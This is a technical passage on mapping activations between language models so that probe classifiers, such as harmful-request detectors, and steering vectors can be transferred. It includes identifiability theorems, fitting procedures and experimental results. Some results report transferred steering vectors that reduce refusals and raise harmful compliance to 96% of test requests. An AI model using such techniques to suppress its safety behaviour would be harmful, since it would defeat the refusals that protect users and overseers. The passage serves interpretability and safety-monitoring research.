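Some readouts also add a bias β to each token's score. Lee and Kondor append a 1 to every activation and each token's β to its readout row, which gives a readout without biases in d + 1 dimensions. The theorem then gives a linear map between the extended activations. Because this map must keep the last coordinate at 1, it acts on the original activation h as Mh + c. The shift c therefore comes from the biases, not from softmax.

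*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved the probability version earlier, assuming a "diversity condition" in place of the full-rank premises. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives a unified statement of several such results.

### Where real models depart from the premises

Two networks give identical outputs when one is the other rewritten in different coordinates, as with the rotated networks in *SliceGPT*. Separately trained models never give exactly the same outputs. Models from different developers often split text into different tokens, so their output scores are for different sets of tokens.

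The premise of equal width cannot be dropped. If the other premises hold, a table of all a model's scores, with one row per token and one column per text, has a rank (the number of linearly independent rows) equal to the model's width. Two models of different widths therefore have score tables of different rank, so their scores cannot all be identical. This rules out an exact linear equivalence of this kind between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, whose widths are 2,304 and 3,584.

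The theorem also covers only the vector that enters the readout, while most classifiers read a layer near the middle of the network. Two networks can compute the same scores in different ways, so identical outputs are weak evidence that their middle layers are related. If one model computes whether a request is harmful at layer 10 and the other does so at layer 20, no linear map can recover the answer from the second model's activations at layer 15. Lee and Kondor leave open whether the theorem extends to earlier layers and suggest that the relation there may be only approximately affine.

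Even at the last layer, a linear map may not fully relate two models' activations, because RMSNorm rescales them just before the readout. Lee and Kondor consider readouts that divide each text's scores by some number, and find that the activations then correspond up to a linear map and a factor that can differ from text to text. This factor can change how a classifier ranks two texts, even when the map is correct.

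### What approximate agreement guarantees

Lee and Kondor also prove a version for scores that are merely close. Suppose that the squared difference between the two score lists, summed over tokens and averaged over texts, is at most ε². Let σ be the smallest singular value of U_S, which is the shortest length that U_S gives to any vector of length 1. Then, for M = U_S⁺U_T,

average of |h_S(x) − M h_T(x)|² ≤ ε²/σ²

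Here U_S⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the matrix that recovers h from U_S h. Multiplying the score difference by U_S⁺ gives the error h_S − M h_T, and it increases a vector's length by a factor of at most 1/σ. With ε = 1, the typical error in the activations is at most 0.5 if σ is 2, but it can be as large as 10 if σ is 0.1. Even when two models' outputs agree well, h_S and M h_T can therefore differ greatly along a direction that hardly affects any token's score.

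The argument doesn't depend on the two models having equal widths, so the bound also holds for a wider or narrower target. But it requires the models' scores to be close, which is a stronger condition than close probabilities. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their probabilities for every other token can be almost the same, but the token's score relative to the others differs by about 6.9. Most of the vocabulary is very improbable after any given text, so these differences can add up to a large ε between models that write nearly the same things.

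### Only the directions that classifiers read

A classifier's score depends on only one direction in activation space, so transferring the classifier requires much less than a match between whole activations. Lee and Kondor build a second theorem on this. Stacking the weights of k classifiers on one model gives a matrix W with k rows. If Wv = 0, moving an activation along the direction v changes none of the scores, so v is invisible to the classifiers. Treating activations that differ only by an invisible direction as the same point gives a smaller space with at most k dimensions, which Lee and Kondor call the probe-visible quotient. For eleven classifiers on a model of width 3,584, at most 11 dimensions have to match, and the other 3,573 can differ in any way.

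The theorem applies to two sets of classifiers, one on each model, where neither set contains redundant classifiers. If both sets can produce the same family of scores across all texts, then an invertible linear map connects their visible quotients. The models don't need equal widths or identical outputs, and the activations can come from any layer.

This covers far more real cases than the readout theorem, but it assumes more of what we would like to know. It assumes that linear classifiers on the target model can already read the same concepts with the same scores. Given that, saying that a map exists on those few dimensions comes close to restating the assumption. The practical difficulty is finding the map without first training classifiers on the target.

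In a synthetic test, Lee and Kondor embedded the same eight concept coordinates in a 64-dimensional source space and a 128-dimensional target space, along with up to 56 dimensions of unrelated variation. They trained five classifiers on the source and fitted maps on 5,000 unlabelled pairs. At the highest level of unrelated variation, matching only the visible quotient gave an accuracy of 0.991 on new concepts that could be expressed in terms of the five classifiers, and matching the full space gave 0.990. Keeping the directions of greatest variance gave 0.573, because the unrelated variation dominated those directions.

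On a concept that the five classifiers could not express, the quotient map scored 0.519, while the full map scored 0.989. The quotient map failed because it discards every direction that the five classifiers ignore. Lee and Kondor consider this failure useful because it shows the user that the classifiers don't cover the concept. The experiment gives no reason to prefer the smaller quotient map if the goal is only to make one existing classifier work on a new model.

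### Model stitching

Researchers were fitting linear maps between networks long before these theorems. In model stitching, they run an input through the first layers of network A, apply a simple map to the activation, and feed the result into the remaining layers of network B. If B still works, A's activation contained the information B uses, in a form that a simple map could convert. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method for image networks in 2015, and Bansal and colleagues revived it in 2021. In 2023, Moschella, Maiorca and their colleagues reported that separately trained encoders differ mainly by maps that preserve angles.

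A stitch trained to make B perform well may learn part of the task itself, which would make B's performance weaker evidence that the two models match. Fitting the stitch to reproduce B's own activations avoids this problem.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the second approach for three pairs of language models. The models in each pair came from one family, meaning that one developer trained them at different sizes on the same data. They fitted an affine map in each direction, with a penalty that pushed the two maps to undo each other. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better.

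| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Starts in smaller, ends in larger | Starts in larger, ends in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

For GPT-2, the first half of a small model combined with the second half of a larger one predicts text as well as the small model alone. The Gemma combination does much worse, typically giving the correct token about 40% of the probability that Gemma-2-9B gives it. An affine map therefore preserves a large part of the activation but loses enough to affect a model's own computation.

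Chen and colleagues also mapped the smaller models' activations into the larger model's space and back, which raised the smaller models' losses by less than 1%. This is weaker evidence of a match, because they trained the maps to invert each other and a wider space can hold a narrower one. Mapping Gemma-2-9B's activations into the 2B model's narrower space and back raised the loss by 13%.

Stitching is a demanding test because the rest of the network uses many directions at once. Sparse autoencoders, which have to reconstruct the whole activation, also became less accurate when transferred. When Chen and colleagues moved one from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the share of variance it failed to explain rose from 0.21 to 0.42. The transferred weights were still a useful starting point for further training, and on the Pythia pair they cut the computation needed for high-quality reconstruction by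 30% to 50%.

Chen and colleagues tested aligned transfer with linear classifiers. They trained the classifiers on Pythia-70M for eight datasets, mapped Pythia-160M's activations into the smaller model's space, and applied the classifiers without retraining. The transferred classifiers were about as accurate as classifiers trained on Pythia-160M itself, even though stitching the same two models together gave worse text prediction than either model alone.

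### Transferred steering vectors

Much of the remaining evidence comes from steering. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations while it generates text, to push the output towards some behaviour. It is usually the difference between class means, the same direction that a mean-difference classifier uses.

Steering vectors and classifiers nevertheless transfer differently. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the inverse of M maps it from source to target. A classifier's weights multiply activations, so the transpose of M maps them instead. In the two-coordinate example above, the source direction (1, 0) becomes (1, 0) in the target if it is a steering vector and (1, 1) if it is a classifier, and these directions are 45 degrees apart. The two results agree only when M is a rotation or reflection, apart from an overall change of scale. Successful steering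 is therefore evidence that a linear map exists, but it doesn't measure how well a classifier would work after transfer through the same map.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das et al., 2025) proposes that an affine map connects the activations of any two models that share a tokeniser and training data, at suitably chosen layers. It assumes a universal set of features, which each model projects into its own, narrower space. The map lifts the source model's activation back into the universal space, then projects it into the target's. The lift can't recover information the source discarded, so the map is exact only if the target discarded that information too, which is probably not the case when the target is larger.

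To support this picture, they regressed the feature directions of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B on those of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, far below the error for random matrices. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because separately trained autoencoders number their features in arbitrary order, so there is no reason to pair feature 17 in one with feature 17 in the other. And if each of the 16,384 directions being predicted has length 1, as is usual, their matrix has a norm of 128. The regression then leaves 79% of the squared norm unexplained, about the same as the 78% that would remain after regressing on 3,584 unrelated columns. Random matrices can have a much larger error simply because their entries are larger.

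The steering experiments are better evidence. Bello and colleagues fitted a map from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of general text. They used it to transfer the smaller model's vectors for 13 traits, such as myopia about rewards, and compared how these vectors and the larger model's own vectors affected the larger model's multiple-choice answers. The average correlation between the effects ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across the traits. In the chat versions, a transferred vector reduced refusals of harmful requests about as much as the larger model's own vector, although each data point averages only 15 responses.

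The text used to fit the map had no special connection to the traits, so the map must have captured structure that the two models share more widely. However, both models come from one family. Chen and colleagues found more uneven results on the same pair when they transferred vectors that change a reply's language. For some languages the transferred vector worked almost as well as the native one, and for others it had almost no effect. Bello and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues, who reported mixed or negative results for affine maps.

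Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, used a linear map fitted by least squares to transfer vectors for eleven concepts across model families, between the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to none of the test requests without steering, but to 96% of them with a harmfulness vector from Qwen2, the same share as with its own vector. The map was necessary, since without it, or with random numbers in its place, the models' probabilities on two-way questions mostly ended up near 50%, which is chance level.

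But they fitted these maps on the same texts that defined the concept, which makes it much easier for the mapped vectors to work. If there are fewer texts than coordinates, least squares normally reproduces the target model's activation on every text exactly. For the seven concepts whose vector is a mean difference, the mapped vector is then identical to the target's own. For the other four, it is a weighted sum of the target's own differences between positive and negative examples. The fitting procedure would therefore produce equal performance even if the two models had nothing else in common.

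Huang and colleagues ran a better test in a second experiment by fitting the map on texts about a different concept. Vectors still pushed the models in the right direction in most cases, but often less strongly. With maps fitted on harmfulness texts, the share of harmful answers ranged from 88% to 98% across the six pairs of models. With maps fitted on other concepts, it was 94% for one pair and between 32% and 64% for the other five, compared with 0% to 4% without steering. Only part of the linear relation between these families therefore extends beyond the texts used to find it.

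### Agreement up to a rotation

The simplest case is a set of models that differ only in their random initialization. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports on nine such copies of Pythia-70M. An autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess. After a rotation fitted on a single batch of activations, its explained variance came within 0.025 of what it achieved on its own model. The rotations looked uniformly random, so the copies had learned nearly the same geometry in unrelated coordinates. These models come closer to the premise of identical outputs than any pair from different families.

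In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested how far this extends to 23 language models from five families, ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. Each direction resembles a classifier's weights because its dot product with a small change in the activation predicts how the word's score will change.

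They first compared the angles between words within each model, which requires no map between models. Their similarity measure is 0 on average for unrelated arrangements and 1 for arrangements that match up to rotation and scale. Between model families, it rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. The readout rows alone gave 0.64, so part of the agreement comes from the readout and the rest from what the layers have learned.

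Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to map 300 other words' directions between models of different families. They steered the receiving model with each mapped direction and with its own direction for the same word, and compared how the two changed other words' probabilities. In the middle of the network, the rank correlation between these changes was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for an unrestricted linear map. In late layers, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.78. Maps fitted on shuffled words gave correlations of zero or below.

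The readout theorem allows any invertible matrix, so it doesn't explain why a rotation should do nearly as well as the best linear map. Murphy and Brostow point out that normalisation removes some of this freedom. In a network with RMSNorm, stretching the activations along one axis would change the outputs, but rotating them would not, so the angles within each model have a definite meaning. Two models could still have different angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the angles match because both models learn the same relations among concepts from the same world, but they don't test this.

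This is the broadest evidence for a linear map between model families, and it comes from held-out words. But it concerns activations averaged over contexts, and only for single-token words. A classifier for harmful requests has to classify a single activation from one context, and averages can match well even when individual activations do not.

### Weak transfer between small models of different families

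An independent experiment on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters found much less agreement in individual contexts. On 10,000 texts, the same kind of similarity measure gave only 0.18 to 0.22 between models from different families, even at the best-matching pair of layers, compared with 0.91 between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Shuffling the texts never produced values as high as those between families, so the similarity was real, though weak.

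Classifiers showed the same contrast. With a linear map fitted on general text, a sports-news classifier transferred between the two Llama models reached 97% accuracy, compared with 98.6% for a native one. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 71% for sports news, 64% for toxicity, and close to the chance level of 50% for sentiment. The experiment tested only one cross-family pair, and a good map may exist even where the fitted one performed poorly. Lee and Kondor's transfer of safety classifiers from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B worked considerably better for most concepts, so the weak results do not hold for every pair of families.

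### A close map that the receiving model could not use

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, found that transfer failed between two models of the same family. They scaled all activations to length 1 and fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The fit looked excellent, with an average cosine of 0.97 between mapped and actual activations. They then inserted mapped activations into Pythia-410M while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

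| Change to Pythia-410M's activations | Questions with the correct answer in the reply |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |
| Small mapped vector added | 9.3% |
| Replaced by mapped vectors | 0.3% |
| Replaced by mapped vectors, rescaled to the right length | 0.8% |
| Replaced by random vectors of the right length | 0.0% |

Adding a small mapped vector made no reliable difference (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +1.3 percentage points). This part of the test had little chance of finding a benefit, because the larger model already had the full question and the smaller one had little to add. The larger model answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, both unmodified and when given written notes from the smaller model.

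The replacement result is more informative. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees, so the part of the error at right angles to the true activation is about a quarter of the activation's length. The later layers read many directions, and in some of them an error of that size is larger than the signal. Zhang and Xin conclude that a good fit between activations does not make them usable inside another model, and they limit the claim to this pair, task and layer.

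Using a transferred classifier doesn't require running the rest of the network, and an error orthogonal to the classifier's weight vector doesn't change its output. The failure in Pythia is therefore compatible with successful classifier transfer, and Chen and colleagues' classifiers did work on a Pythia pair whose stitched predictions were poor. However, a cosine of 0.97 doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work, because the error could lie mostly along its weight vector.

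## Kinds of affine map, how they are fitted and how a classifier passes through them

Whether a classifier still works after aligned transfer depends on the kind of affine map and how it is fitted. The map turns a target activation h into Mh + c, an estimate of the activation the source model would have produced for the same text. The matrix M has one row per source coordinate and one column per target coordinate, and the vector c has one entry per source coordinate.

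### From a shift to a full matrix

Experimenters often restrict M to a particular kind of matrix, and the restriction determines which differences between two models the map can undo. The table lists the number of free parameters in each kind of map when both models have a width of 4,096.

| Map | Form | Free numbers | Difference it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | h + c | 4,096 | A change in the average activation |
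| Scale and shift per coordinate | aᵢhᵢ + cᵢ for each i | 8,192 | Single coordinates that grew or shrank |
| Rank-8 correction with shift | h + UVᵀh + c, where U and V have 8 columns | About 70,000 | A change that depends on eight directions |
| Rotation with shift | Rh + c, where RᵀR = I | About 8.4 million | Any turn or reflection of the axes |
| Full affine map | Mh + c | About 16.8 million | Any linear distortion |

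A shift or a per-coordinate scaling makes sense only if each coordinate has the same role in the target as in the source, which is plausible when the target is a successor to the source but in few other cases. If a classifier standardises its inputs, as Tsatsos's classifiers do, replacing the source's means and standard deviations with the target's is equivalent to scaling and shifting each coordinate so that these statistics match across the two models. This special case of per-coordinate scaling doesn't require paired texts, since each mean and standard deviation comes from one model alone.

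The rank-8 correction adds a term UVᵀh to the activation. U and V have 4,096 × 8 entries each, or 65,536 in total, and the shift adds another 4,096. The correction is zero for any activation at right angles to the eight columns of V, so it also suits a successor that has changed in only a few respects. One way to get a low-rank map is to fit a full matrix and keep only its largest components, as *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) does for maps between neighbouring layers of one model. Fitting the map at low rank from the start can give a much better result. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), which maps between layers of GPT-2 Small, cutting a full map down to rank 64 raised the error in the predicted next-token probabilities by 54%, while a map trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the full one.

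A 4,096 × 4,096 rotation matrix has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 free parameters, about half as many as an unrestricted matrix of that size. The first column must have length 1, which leaves 4,095 numbers free. The second must also be perpendicular to the first, which leaves 4,094, and so on down to zero. Rotations and reflections preserve all distances and angles, so they can only correct a difference in orientation. Some experimenters add one more parameter, a scale factor common to all directions.

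A full affine map can also stretch and shear the space. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fits such a map between the final activations of independently trained models without changing either model.

When the widths differ, the first three kinds of map in the table cannot be used, and a rotation becomes a rectangular matrix whose rows or columns are mutually perpendicular and have length 1. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) handles this by padding the narrower activations with zeros. If the target is wider than the source, the map has to discard some of the target's directions.

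### Why the count overstates what a fit learns

Fitting begins by centring, or subtracting each model's average activation from each of its activations. The N centred activations in each model then add up to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most N − 1 dimensions. With two texts, for example, the centred activations lie on one line through the origin and contain information about that line only.

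With 600 anchor texts, the activations span at most 599 of the 4,096 dimensions. The data don't determine how M should act on the remaining 3,497, so that depends on the fitting procedure. Alpman and Altun's rotations and ridge regression both send those dimensions to zero. The rotations therefore have rank at most 599 and preserve lengths and angles only within the subspace the activations span. Any part of the target's activation outside that subspace has no effect on the transferred score.

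Within the subspace, the map takes 599 dimensions to 599 dimensions. An unrestricted matrix then has 358,801 free parameters and a rotation has 179,101, about 2% of the counts in the table.

The true rank can be far below N − 1. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, fitted rotations between small image classifiers of width 512 using 1,000 calibration images, but the activations spanned only 45 to 50 dimensions. Replacing the undetermined part of each rotation with random alternatives did not change the outputs on new images, because the new activations stayed within the same dimensions.

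Truong and Phan's networks are an extreme case because they had been trained until all images of one digit produced nearly the same activation. A language model's activations vary in many more directions, so a new prompt's activation can easily have a component that the anchors did not cover. The number of pairs a classifier needs therefore has to be found by experiment.

### Fitting a rotation

The orthogonal Procrustes procedure finds the rotation or reflection with the smallest total squared error on the anchor texts. It has an exact solution, so it requires no iterative training or tuning.

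1. Collect pairs. Run N anchor texts through both models and record the target activation xᵢ and the source activation yᵢ of each text.
2. Centre. Subtract the target mean x̄ from every xᵢ and the source mean ȳ from every yᵢ.
3. Multiply. Add up the products yᵢxᵢᵀ of the centred activations to get a matrix C. Its entry in row j and column k measures how strongly source coordinate j and target coordinate k vary together.
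4. Decompose. Compute the singular value decomposition C = USVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries.
5. Form the map. The rotation is R = UVᵀ, and the shift is c = ȳ − Rx̄.

To see why this works, expand the squared error for one text:

|Rx − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2y·Rx

A rotation does not change the length of x, so only the last term depends on R. The best rotation therefore maximises the sum of y·Rx over all texts. That sum equals the sum of the singular values in S, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of UᵀRV. Since UᵀRV is orthogonal, none of its entries exceeds 1. Setting R = UVᵀ maximises the sum because it makes UᵀRV the identity matrix, whose diagonal entries are all 1.

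At a width of 4,096, step 4 would decompose a matrix with 16.8 million entries. When there are fewer texts than coordinates, Alpman and Altun first compress both sets of activations with a QR factorisation, which expresses them using at most N perpendicular directions. Step 4 then only has to decompose an N × N matrix. They also discard singular values smaller than a hundred-thousandth of the largest, because these small values mostly reflect rounding error.

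This example reuses the four texts from the earlier two-coordinate example, in which the source's first coordinate encodes harmfulness and its second distinguishes questions from statements. This time the target rotates the activations by 90 degrees, doubles the harmfulness signal and shifts everything by (5, 3). The last column of the table is for a ridge map with a penalty of 4, which is discussed later.

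| Text | Source | Target | Target, centred | After rotation | After ridge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (2, 1) | (4, 7) | (−1, 4) | (4, 1) | (1.88, 0.5) |
| Harmful statement | (2, −1) | (6, 7) | (1, 4) | (4, −1) | (1.88, −0.5) |
| Harmless question | (−2, 1) | (4, −1) | (−1, −4) | (−4, 1) | (−1.88, 0.5) |
| Harmless statement | (−2, −1) | (6, −1) | (1, −4) | (−4, −1) | (−1.88, −0.5) |

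The source activations already average zero. Multiplying and adding gives a matrix C with rows (0, 32) and (−4, 0), whose singular values are 32 and 4. The Procrustes solution replaces both singular values with 1, so R has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The shift is c = −R(5, 3) = (−3, 5), so the complete map takes (h₁, h₂) to (h₂ − 3, 5 − h₁).

This map puts harmfulness back on the first coordinate and the question signal on the second, but it can't undo the doubling. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026) measures the remaining error by dividing its total size by the size of the activations being matched. In this example the ratio is 0.89, which looks like a failed fit even though the rotation is right. Adding a single scale factor of 0.53 lowers it to 0.22. Useful maps can also have large ratios in practice. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026)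 reports ratios of 0.79 to 0.93 at one layer for rotations between language models, and neither an affine map nor a small neural network retrieved matching texts better than the rotations did.

### Fitting a ridge map

A ridge map drops the requirement that M be a rotation. It minimises the total squared error on the anchor texts plus a penalty α on the sum of M's squared entries. This problem also has an exact solution. If G is the sum of the products xᵢxᵢᵀ of the centred target activations, then

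M = C(G + αI)⁻¹ and c = ȳ − Mx̄

Without the penalty, this is ordinary least squares. With fewer texts than coordinates, G has no inverse and infinitely many matrices fit the anchors equally well. Any positive α makes the solution unique.

In the example, G is diagonal with entries 4 and 64. Least squares (α = 0) gives M the rows (0, 0.5) and (−1, 0), which recovers all four source activations exactly. With α = 4 the rows become (0, 0.47) and (−0.5, 0).

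The penalty shrinks the harmfulness signal by 6% and the question signal by 50%. In general, ridge multiplies the least-squares solution along each principal direction of the target's activations by v/(v + α), where v is the anchors' total squared spread in that direction. It therefore shrinks the solution most in directions where the anchor texts vary little, even if a classifier depends on those directions.

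Researchers usually try several values of α and keep the one that best predicts activations on held-out texts. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted their maps on 12,800 Wikipedia passages and chose α using 3,200 others. This method doesn't use concept labels, so it favours maps that predict activations well on ordinary text, which may not produce a good classifier.

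The direction of the regression also matters. Suppose a source coordinate and a target coordinate each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Predicting the source from the target gives a slope of 0.8. Predicting the target from the source also gives 0.8, and inverting that map gives 1.25. In one dimension the two slopes differ only in scale, but across thousands of dimensions with different correlations, the two methods give the transferred classifier different directions. The classifier takes source activations as input, so the regression should predict them from target activations.

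Procrustes avoids this problem because exchanging the two models transposes C, which transposes R, and the transpose of a rotation is its inverse. For unrestricted maps, Chen and colleagues address the same problem by penalizing maps that fail to undo each other.

### The rule for classifiers

The source classifier scores a source activation y as w·y + b. Replacing y with its estimate Mh + c gives

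w·(Mh + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h + (b + w·c)

The right-hand side is a linear classifier on the target's own activations, with weights Mᵀw and offset b + w·c. This weight vector and offset contain everything the map contributes to the classifier, whether the map had 4,096 free parameters or 16.8 million. A chain of affine maps through an intermediate model collapses in the same way, but nonlinear maps don't. Alpman and Altun's neural and kernel maps had to run on every prompt and took about 1 to 20 milliseconds on a processor, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for a collapsed rotation.

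In the example, the source classifier for harmfulness has w = (1, 0) and b = 0. The rotation changes its weights to (0, 1) and its offset to −3, so the score is h₂ − 3. The two harmful texts each score 4 and the two harmless ones −4, compared with 2 and −2 in the source. The ridge map gives the score 0.47h₂ − 1.41, which is 1.88 for the harmful texts and −1.88 for the harmless ones. With either map, the classifier ranks both harmful texts above both harmless ones. Without a map, the original classifier gives the harmful texts scores of 4 and 6 and the harmless texts the same two scores, so its AUROC is 0.5.

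A classifier that standardises its inputs must be converted to an equivalent classifier for raw activations before the rule applies. This means dividing each weight wᵢ by sᵢ and subtracting the sum of wᵢmᵢ/sᵢ from the offset, where mᵢ and sᵢ are the source's mean and standard deviation for coordinate i. The transpose then acts on the rescaled weights.

The same rule applies to a language model's final readout, because each of its rows is a linear classifier for one token. In Lee and Kondor's theorem on models with identical outputs, the matrix that converts the readout rows is the inverse transpose of the matrix that converts the activations, as for a transferred classifier.

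The algebra is exact, but the accuracy of the transferred score depends on the accuracy of the estimate Mh + c. Truong and Phan tested the algebra and the estimate separately. After a change of coordinates, their image classifiers reproduced their original outputs on activations from the same network with a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁵. When they applied the converted classifiers to another network's activations, the error was about 13%.

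For a ridge map, one can skip the matrix altogether. Substituting the ridge solution into the rule gives

Mᵀw = (G + αI)⁻¹ Σ xᵢ(w·yᵢ)

This is the formula for a ridge regression that predicts the source classifier's score w·yᵢ from the target activation xᵢ. Fitting a full map and moving the classifier through it therefore gives the same weights as running the anchor texts through both models, recording the source classifier's scores and fitting 4,096 weights to them. Alpman and Altun call this shortcut "score distillation". They choose a separate penalty for each classifier, so their weights can differ from those produced by a full map with one shared penalty.

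This shortcut does not work for a rotation, because its directions cannot be fitted independently. The transferred weights therefore depend on how the two models' full activations align, not only on the classifier's scores. But once fitted, the same rotation can transfer any number of classifiers.

### What a shift can change

With a pure shift, M is the identity matrix. The weights remain w and only the offset changes, by w·c, so the AUROC is the same as with direct transfer. If the unchanged classifier ranks prompts badly on the successor, a shift will not improve the ranking.

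The threshold does depend on the shift. The fitted shift, c = ȳ − x̄, has 4,096 numbers, but a single classifier uses only the combination w·c. This is the classifier's average score on the source's activations for the anchor texts minus its average score on the target's. If these averages are −1.2 and −0.4, the shift lowers every target score by 0.8, so a filter that blocks prompts scoring above 1 blocks those that would score above 1.8 without the shift.

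For the same reason, neither the shift in any affine map nor a common positive scale factor affects AUROC, which depends only on the direction of Mᵀw. Scaling the coordinates separately can change AUROC, because it alters the relative sizes of the weights and so changes the classifier's direction.

### The rule for steering vectors

Steering vectors pass from source to target through the inverse of M, as explained earlier. Two models of different widths have no exact inverse between them, so one fits a separate forward map, which takes a source activation y to Fy + g. Adding a steering vector δ to y changes the result by

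F(y + δ) + g − (Fy + g) = Fδ

The shift g cancels, and the transferred steering vector is Fδ.

If F is the exact inverse of M, the classifier rule and the steering rule together keep an important quantity fixed. In the source model, adding δ raises the classifier's score by w·δ. In the target model, the transferred vector raises the transferred classifier's score by

(Mᵀw)·(M⁻¹δ) = w·δ

which is the same amount. Take w = δ = (1, 1) in the example, with the least-squares map. The classifier becomes (−1, 0.5) and the steering vector becomes (−1, 2). They started as the same vector and are now 37 degrees apart, but their dot product is still 2.

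Using the steering rule for this classifier would give it the wrong weights, (−1, 2). In the source model, harmfulness contributes 2 points to a harmful question's score and the question signal contributes 1. In the target model, the wrong weights change these contributions to 8 and 1, because the target's doubling of the harmfulness signal is applied twice, once in the activations and once in the weights.

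Transferring a sparse autoencoder requires both rules. Chen and colleagues pass its encoder, which computes the feature strengths, through the target-to-source map, and its decoder, which reconstructs the activation, through the source-to-target map. They stated both rules before Sadeghi and Becker tested them.

The difference already exists inside a single model. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes a classifier's weight vector as belonging to the dual space, the space of linear functions on activations, and points out that people still commonly add it directly to an activation to steer the model. The mismatch is easy to overlook because weight vectors and activations are both lists of d numbers.

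When two models are aligned with a rotation, the two rules give the same result because a rotation's inverse is its transpose, but the choice between them matters when the models are aligned with a ridge map.

### A test of both rules

Sadeghi and Becker tested each rule on both kinds of object in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They took activations at the last token, from a layer about 44% of the way through each network. The concepts were truthfulness, using true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. They tested both concepts on each of the six ordered pairs of models, for a total of twelve tests.

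In each model they computed directions along the scale described earlier, which runs from the mean difference towards the covariance-adjusted classifier. For classification, they used the point on this scale that worked best in the target model, where native classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Choosing that point requires labels from the target, which a user of aligned transfer would normally lack. But the best point was similar in all three models, so the choice probably had little effect.

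For steering, they used the mean difference and measured how far it moved the model's preference between true and false answers, or between positive and negative words. Stronger steering always has more effect, so they compared vectors at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

The table gives the share of the native result that each transferred direction kept. For classifiers, this is retention as defined earlier, and for steering, it is the transferred direction's effect divided by the native direction's effect.

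| Use and model pairs | Moved by the classifier rule | Moved by the steering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying, into Gemma | 86% to 91% | −10% to 17% |
| Classifying, into Llama or Qwen | 81% to 91% | 62% to 87% |
| Steering, from Gemma | −13% to 7% | 62% to 81% |
| Steering, from Llama or Qwen | 21% to 85% | 44% to 93% |

The correct rule performed better than the wrong one in all twelve tests for each use. The wrong rule reduced performance moderately in some model pairs and almost entirely in others, and all of the complete failures involved Gemma. Classifiers moved into Gemma by the steering rule performed near chance, and mean differences moved out of Gemma by the classifier rule did not steer the target model.

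Gemma is unusual in that its own mean difference hardly separates the classes (AUROC 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment), although steering along it does change the model's behaviour. Most of that vector lies in directions along which Gemma's activations vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. The steering rule maps a change in the source's activations to a change in Gemma's without accounting for this variation, so a classifier transferred with it probably picks up the unrelated variation. The classifier rule avoids this because its map predicts source activations from Gemma's and gives little weight to variation that doesn't help the prediction.

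Under the correct rules, classifiers kept a larger share than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 tests. Sadeghi and Becker treat this only as a tendency, because nine of the twelve results were inconclusive by the thresholds they had fixed in advance for calling a concept shared between two models. The two percentages also measure different things, and AUROC understates how much separation a very accurate classifier loses. When measured by separation, the transferred classifiers kept 65% to 79% and were ahead of steering in nine tests. The twelve results are also not independent, since they come from three models and every test shares a model with several others.

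The results were similar for a third concept, whether the model is unable to answer a factual question. Classifiers kept 89% to 96% of the native AUROC above chance, and steering vectors kept 30% to 79% of the native effect.

Errors in the maps may cause part of the steering loss. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in held-out neutral text but only 13% to 47% in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Such errors affect a steering vector more than a classifier, because an error in any direction pushes the model in an unintended way and uses up part of the permitted disturbance.

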